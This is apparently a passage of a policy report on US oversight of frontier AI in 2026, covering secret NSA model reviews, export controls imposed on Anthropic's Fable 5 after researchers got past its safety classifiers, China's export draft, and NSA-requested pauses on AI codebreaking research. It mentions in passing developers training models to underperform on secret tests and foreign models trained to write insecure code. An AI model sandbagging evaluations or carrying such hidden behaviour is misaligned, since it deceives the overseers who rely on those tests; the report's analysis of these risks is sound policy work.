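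"Voluntary" therefore accurately describes what the order requires, but the government still has influence over a large company with closed models and many foreign customers. It has less influence over a developer that has already published its weights, and less still over one in China.

### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons for the NSA to keep its tests secret. If a developer knew the exact tasks, it could train a model to do badly on them, which would keep the model below the threshold without making it any safer. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which hacking skills the NSA considered most dangerous, and perhaps which flaws or methods it already knew about. The order gives no reason for classifying the tests.

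These reasons do not apply to most of the framework. Without revealing any of the tests, the government could publish how long a review lasts, who can become a trusted partner and how to challenge a decision. The order does not require it to keep those rules secret. The White House declined to explain its decision, and Forlini said it might have wanted to protect national security or to avoid input from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

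The lack of a way to challenge decisions was a central concern of the senators' letter. Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent it to the administration on 3 August. Their nine questions included whether a company would receive notice, could present technical evidence and could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from a capability that posed an unacceptable risk. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

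In a question about informal pressure, the senators asked what legal authority officials had for telling a company to change a model, especially if the company might otherwise face export controls, and how those officials recorded such requests. Without a record, Congress would have trouble finding out whether a change had been the company's idea.

The companies may not know what is expected of them. In June, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The August framework may have made the system more predictable for the companies that saw it, but this gives them an advantage over those that didn't. Companies that know the rules can design their tests and safeguards to suit them and plan releases around the review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that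 a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

Early access could also give a bank or a software company an advantage over competitors that had to wait. Conner describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party a new model before an election but not the other. There is no public evidence that anyone has chosen partners for political reasons, but without published criteria or a public list, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

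Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). She co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. VandeHei, however, thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models thoroughly. That may be true of the most advanced hacking tests, but CAISI, a civilian body, tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch. Congress could give a civilian agency the final decision and still have the NSA do the classified testing.

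*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but having someone outside the NSA check them. At present the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so an error might go unnoticed. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would do the checking, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but they would be less independent of the government because they already work for some of the agencies whose tests they would be checking.

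### The European Union's published powers

The EU's AI Act shows that a government can publish its rules and still examine powerful models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model should be an exception. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines, which developers can challenge in court. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

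A developer can calculate whether its model has passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, but not whether it has passed the NSA's. However, training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A small, efficient model might stay below the European threshold and still be very good at hacking, which the NSA measures directly. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as risky, but it first has to learn what they can do.

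The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, but they don't normally need the Commission's permission to launch one. The Commission also can't make a company offer its model in Europe. In April, a Commission spokesman said it was in talks with Anthropic about the company's models, including advanced ones not yet released there.

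## Export controls on AI models

Developers may decline to show the US government a model under Executive Order 14409, but they must comply with export controls, and violating one can be a crime. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners everywhere from using two Anthropic models. Foreigners had been sending requests to the models over the internet and receiving answers, while the models themselves stayed under Anthropic's control. Whether American law counts this as an export is disputed.

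### When using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through regulations. BIS can put an item on a control list, so that exporters need a licence to send it to certain countries. It can also require a licence for particular users or purposes, or privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

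Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does.

| Way of sharing a model | Does US export law cover it? |
|---|---|
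| Sending a closed model's weights abroad | Yes, if BIS requires a licence for them |
| Giving the weights to a foreign employee in the United States | Probably, as a deemed export, if BIS controls them |
| Giving a foreigner an answer that contains controlled technical knowledge | Arguably, for that answer |
| Letting someone abroad use the model through a service | Disputed |
| Letting a foreigner in the United States use the model through a service | Disputed, with a weaker case for control |
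| Letting anyone download weights that are already public | Generally not |

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export control law fits a model's weights best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so controlling the export of weights would mostly affect the developer's own foreign staff.

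A model's answers could also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers instructions for building hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify barring foreigners from the whole model only if the developer's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

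Most of the dispute is about ordinary use of the service. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Someone who uses a model sees its answers but not its weights or code. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

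The government could reply that a model's answers give away some of its technology, because a rival can use them for distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every use of a model a controlled release either. Distillation is a good reason to stop a customer who is collecting answers on a huge scale, but a poor reason to treat a single question as an export.

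In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't cover such access. But legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, and Freshfields notes that remote access to controlled technology can already be an export in some circumstances. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July.

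### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. It did not control freely available weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO.

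That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. But the rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed the entry for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if officials had enforced the 2025 rule, it would not have settled the argument about Anthropic's customers, because it controlled the weights and not the use of a service.

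On the same day, BIS limited some remote use of American technology without calling that use an export. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the chips cross a border or change hands in a foreign country, the rule has a firmer legal basis than a rule on the questions sent to a model and the answers it returns. It makes it harder for a Chinese company to train or run its own large model, but does not stop anyone from using an American one.

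### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. The two differed only in their safeguards, as did the later 5.2 versions, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). To keep the public from using Fable 5 for hacking, the company ran smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside it. When a classifier flagged a request as too risky, the service passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that a person who got slightly past them would get help only with routine security work.

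Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

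Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. After more testing, it reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration.

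Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but it named the models it had tested so that others could check. The Commerce Department declined to explain its decision when journalists asked. On the public evidence, the Amazon method seems to have exposed a real failure of the safeguards but given little help to an attacker who already had another good model, though Sacks may have known something that isn't public.

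### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that, until further notice, it would need a licence to provide two of its AI models to any other country or to a foreign person anywhere. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted, citizens of allied countries.

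The letter did not bar Americans from either model, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A network address shows roughly where a computer is but not its user's nationality, and many people reach a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that an American business could breach the ban if one of its internal tools automatically passed along a foreign contractor's request. Anthropic kept its other models running.

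Building a citizenship check would have been possible, but not in 90 minutes for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The check would also have created the large store of identity documents that makes identity rules for chatbots risky.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the roughly 100 organisations on an approved list. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote in a letter that his department had considered "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching people who shouldn't have it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

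Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the approved organisations could also give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's foreign staff regained access. Two weeks after deciding access by nationality, the Commerce Department was approving organisations and relying on them to manage their own staff. This approach is easier to carry out and probably a better way to judge risk, since an employer can know a good deal about an employee besides citizenship.

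Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for withdrawing the model while Anthropic improved them is weaker.

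The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic listed four:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
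- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic described some of these commitments as a continuation of earlier work. The first commitment is close to what the executive order invites developers to do voluntarily. Anthropic made it publicly on the day it got its models back, so the government may have obtained through the export control something it could only request under the order.

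Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind it, CyberScoop reported. The settlement covered one company and did not specify what kind of jailbreak would lead officials to restrict other developers' models.

### Did Lutnick have the authority?

Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that requires licences for items that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, might use. Officials worried that such services would use the two models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. This stated intelligence motive concerns what foreign services might do with the models, and is not evidence that American agencies wanted to keep the models scarce for their own operations.

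The regulation covers a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. One defence of this wider scope is that a Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account under his real name, so a ban on Chinese users alone would miss him. Rozenshtein thinks a total ban would need such a preventive justification, which depends on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough. But the officer could also evade a ban on all foreigners by posing as an American. The ban would have kept him out only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which the letter did not require.

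Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether his department had followed the public notice process that they believed this section required. The twelve questions in their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included who had prepared the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

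On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government. The company argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a judge to vacate the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was no longer an order to vacate.

The Treasury Department has broader powers under a national emergency law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from that law, and Legion argued that the exemption covered Fable 5 and its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that no single set of powers squarely supports the directive. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "plausible".

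The department's authority is therefore strongest over foreign employees who handle the weights, more doubtful over customers abroad, and weakest over foreigners in the United States who only type questions. A letter limited to the weights would have been easier to defend in court, but it would not have addressed a jailbreak in a public service.

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Two weeks later, however, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability. That suggests the concern was not only about Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request before its model launched, while Anthropic received an order after its model had launched.

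### Controls that name a model

Lutnick's letter applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name. The America First Policy Institute, which supports such controls, cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and was not covered. Anthropic's foreign employees could then have used this stronger model while barred from using Mythos 5. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of those the public knew about, and it wants companies to tell the government about such models.

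It also estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. The institute sees this as a security risk because foreign governments could recruit or pressure some of them. Rozenshtein points out that excluding them could leave a company without the researchers it needs to fix the fault that worried the government. Both points are reasonable, but they support checking individual employees more than banning all foreigners. The government could investigate a researcher's ties to a foreign intelligence service, and a ban would miss the Americans who pose a risk.

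### China's draft

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, some of them related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For example, a developer in Hangzhou could let customers in Brazil use its model remotely without permission, but might need permission to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre. Because the draft does not restrict remote use, it avoids the main legal problem in the Fable 5 case.

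Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The exemption for published work is also practical, because China can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

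Some future releases could still be subject to control under the draft. If the next version of an open-weight model includes a listed technology, its developer may have to go through the simplified process first, which would give Beijing a chance to delay or refuse the release. China has already started collecting information. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

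### Keeping Chinese models out

American export controls can't stop Americans from using foreign models, and many American companies use them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The report gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen acknowledged that the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, but called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove them.

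The chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as a substitute. The government can enforce a procurement ban much more easily than a ban on downloads, because it can require contractors to declare which models they use and end the contracts of those that lie.

A contractor may not know that it is using a Chinese model, because anyone can take one, train it further and sell the result under a new name. The contractor may also buy it from a supplier's supplier. The proposed ban would therefore require records of where a model came from, which many small software companies don't keep.

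The security risk also depends on how a company uses the model. A provider in China can read requests sent to its service, but a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not send any data to China. The remaining danger is that the developer may have trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, for example by writing insecure code, which is hard to rule out by testing. This is a good reason to keep such a model away from the controls of a power station, but a weaker reason to avoid it for low-stakes work such as sorting restaurant reviews.

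### Allies

In June, Anthropic expanded its Mythos programme to organisations in 15 countries. Ten days after it announced the expansion, foreigners lost access to both of the company's newest models. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but did not say by how much. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June, it was still working with the government to restore access for the programme's international partners.

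Allied governments were already considering how to depend less on American models before the Fable 5 order. RUSI describes a European Commission package to develop European AI tools and infrastructure, and a British group, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI argues that the order strengthened the case for these existing projects by showing that Washington could cut off an ally overnight. A national model would solve that problem only if it were good enough to replace the American one, and its builders would have to keep paying for successors.

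Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards Chinese open-weight models. RANE, a risk consultancy, argued that the restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers.

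The June order's effect is hard to judge. Chinese models were popular before it, and the House chairmen's examples show that even American companies, which face no threat of an export ban, choose them for price and convenience. But a government that worries about losing access has an extra reason to prefer a model it can download, because foreign officials can't switch off a copy that runs on the government's own computers.

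Washington could avoid much of this harm by licensing allies. Lutnick's first letter included a procedure for licence applications, and his second showed that the department could approve a list of organisations within two weeks. Officials could also approve allied intelligence agencies, banks and electricity companies, and could exempt entire countries if they wanted to include ordinary users. This would still keep the models from the Chinese and Russian services that officials said worried them, to the extent that identity checks work.

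Licences are a good answer to allies' complaint that they lost access, but only a partial answer to their fear of losing it again. American partners and allies also protested against the Biden administration's 2025 rule, which sorted countries into tiers. A licence leaves the final decision to the US government, so an allied agency that builds its defences around an American model still has to plan for losing it. A guaranteed notice period would help, since Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice in June.

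## Limits on AI research into codebreaking

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly stopped using AI to look for new ways of breaking encryption, at the NSA's request. Unlike export controls and lists of approved users, which limit who can use a model, a research pause limits what even its developer can find out with it. Officials have a better case for delay here than with ordinary software flaws, because replacing weak encryption worldwide takes years. But the reported pause also stops work that could show whether encryption is safe, since cryptographers test encryption by trying to break it.

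### Why a broken code is hard to fix

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and city power grids, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Two people who already share a key can use it to exchange messages. A shopper and an online shop that have never met don't share one, so they rely on public-key encryption, in which each key has two parts. Anyone can use the public part to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private part can unscramble it. Browsers use public-key methods to agree on a temporary key with a website, and to check a digital signature that proves the site is genuine.

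Most public-key cryptography on the web uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Each relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo. In RSA, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to break it have failed, but nobody has proved that it is safe. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warned that AI might break these "shaky math assumptions".

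Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems, which its designers believe even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments' deadlines for switching run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*).

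Switching takes so long because a mathematical weakness affects every correct implementation of a method. A browser maker can fix a programming mistake by updating its own code. If the mathematics of RSA is weak, the only lasting repair is a different method, and the machines at both ends of a connection have to support it. Some of those machines are payment terminals, cars and satellites that are hard to update.

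Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once they learn how. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2026 NSA warning that adversaries were already collecting traffic for this purpose. If a foreign ministry needs five years to switch to new encryption and its messages must stay secret for twenty, the old encryption has to hold for 25 years to protect the last messages sent with it. Switching sooner does not protect messages already recorded. By contrast, a forged signature is useful only while people still accept the old signature method, but during that time a forger could pass off malicious software as an official update.

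### Private warnings and reported pauses

VandeHei reported that the Trump administration and the AI companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei did not name his sources, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

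On 6 December, Reuters added dates, citing two unnamed people. The Jerusalem Post carried the story under the headline *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

| Company | Reported pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a "holding pattern" since October | One of Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Google | Almost complete standstill in November | Reuters' two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | "Recently", as of 30 November | The Information, with Reuters' sources attributing it to an NSA request |

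*The New York Times* had also reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three companies confirmed a pause to Reuters. The pauses are probably real, since four news organisations described much the same thing, but the details of their scope and dates come from very few people.

### The lattice results

Anthropic published new research on encryption on 30 November, even though its pause had reportedly begun in October. It may have finished the work before the pause, or the NSA may not have objected to this kind of research. The research concerned lattices, which are grids of points in very many dimensions. Finding a way around such a grid is easy with the secret key but very hard without it (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026). Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM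 and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient but may help an attacker.

Anthropic's AI found a quantum method that exploits this pattern. For lattices with a fixed number of structured pieces, the method means that making each piece larger adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought. If the computation needed for an attack grew in proportion to 2 to the power *n*, where *n* is the size of each piece, doubling *n* would square the computation. With the new method, it grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*. If constants are ignored and logarithms are taken to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the computation only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

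However, the ignored constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, estimated how many operations the attack would need in practice. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from feasible. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more pieces, so the improvement does not directly apply to how they scale.

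The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) sounded more alarmed. In *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that cryptographers could no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, though he too thought the attack impractical. He was describing how the resources needed for an attack grow, while CIRG was mostly describing the resources needed now, so their accounts are compatible. Anthropic itself said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

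In the same research, Anthropic found no better attack that uses ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also advises organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics and to build systems in which they can quickly replace a method that fails.

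### A week in December

The NSA's public warning on 2 December was about different discoveries. The agency told people who run national security systems, such as those that hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Its existing rules already set them a deadline of 1 January, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved, including some that many websites use.

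In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA that day, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They also pointed to Executive Order 14412, issued in June and meant to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call. VandeHei wrote that the AI companies were pleased and that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than they expected.

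On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a statement published by Anthropic (2026) that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

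The statement did not mention a pause or name an affected method. It can also seem to conflict with VandeHei's report that the companies had not broken encryption. One explanation is that a weakness can greatly reduce the resources an attack needs while still leaving it impractical. Cryptographers often call a method "broken" at that point, even though nobody can yet use the attack to read a message.

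Reuters reported the next day that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. Its two unnamed sources described three:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on encryption.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant codebreaking result.
- Companies would limit how far customers could use their models to look for weaknesses in encryption methods.

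Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The clearance rule might be the most disruptive because the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and many researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. Limits on customers would be easier to introduce, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already adding safeguards. But a filter could also block a student studying known attacks or a bank checking its own systems.

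On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down but, as DiMolfetta noted, left open whether it had asked for a pause. A narrow pause on codebreaking could be consistent with the denial if the NSA meant AI development as a whole.

### What a pause could protect

Delay is more useful here than with a software flaw, because most organisations would have no quick way to protect themselves if an attack on RSA appeared tomorrow. Every month without one lets more of them switch away from RSA. Even a pause that ended long before 2035 could help if banks, hospitals and telephone companies used it to replace their most important systems. Delay is also the only protection left for traffic that spies have already recorded, and it helps because some secrets lose their value as they age.

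A pause also leaves less for a foreign intelligence service to steal. VandeHei reported that American intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A mathematical attack may be only a few pages long, which makes it far easier to copy than a large model's weights, and it would work without the model that found it. But if the companies are right that their models could find an attack given enough computing power, someone who stole a model could use it to do the research. The companies therefore still have to protect their weights during a pause.

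On a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when". His support is useful evidence because he knows what his company found and would normally want fewer limits on its research. But OpenAI had needed the same government's goodwill to launch GPT-5.6 that summer. Supporting government control over sensitive findings is also somewhat different from saying that research should stop.

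### What defenders would not learn

The joint statement that OpenAI signed cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies' experience supports this view. They found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, and a third capable laboratory might do so too, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that testing encryption makes it stronger.

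Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also says that telling AI companies to stop this research is unwise and won't work. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts both insist that controls would harm national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". None of these critics can know how soon a rival would find the same weaknesses, and if it took two years, a pause could still be quite valuable.

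The objection about defenders seems stronger, because an organisation with thousands of systems can't decide well which to replace first without knowing which methods are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If so, a longer key might protect some systems for a while, but it might not if Prince's broader advice is right.

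Without details, some people will do too little and others will rush. Soghoian worries about a hurried worldwide upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing for the year 2000 computer bug, and warns that a badly managed change can take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, urged calm and said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. He understands that people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

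Partial secrecy may also protect less than officials hope. The agencies announced that a weakness existed, and the NSA's list of methods to remove gave experts like Valsorda a clue about where to look. Similarly, before the lattice papers came out, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson reported that another person used Gemini and Fable to guess titles until one matched the hash. Guessing a title is much easier than finding an attack, but a rival who knows that an attack exists will at least be more willing to spend computing power looking for it.

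A broad pause would also stop research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the replacements that organisations are being urged to adopt. It would be far better to find a serious fault in them before the whole world has switched. Anthropic's lattice research is the best evidence for this, because it revealed a possible problem with structured lattices and gave people more reason to trust unstructured ones. CIRG asked AI companies for more such work, and wants them to report what they tried, how hard they tried and which systems resisted. The NSA could allow research on the new standards while limiting attacks on the old ones, but it is unclear whether its proposals make this distinction, and mathematical ideas from one kind of research sometimes apply to the other.

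### If the NSA looks first

A "first look" raises a different concern from a pause. If companies had to tell the NSA about a new attack on encryption first and say nothing until it agreed, the agency would have an incentive to delay. The NSA reads foreign communications, so the attack could be extremely useful to it, much like a secret software flaw but longer-lasting. It could also use the attack on recorded communications without touching the target's computers, so the target might never find out.

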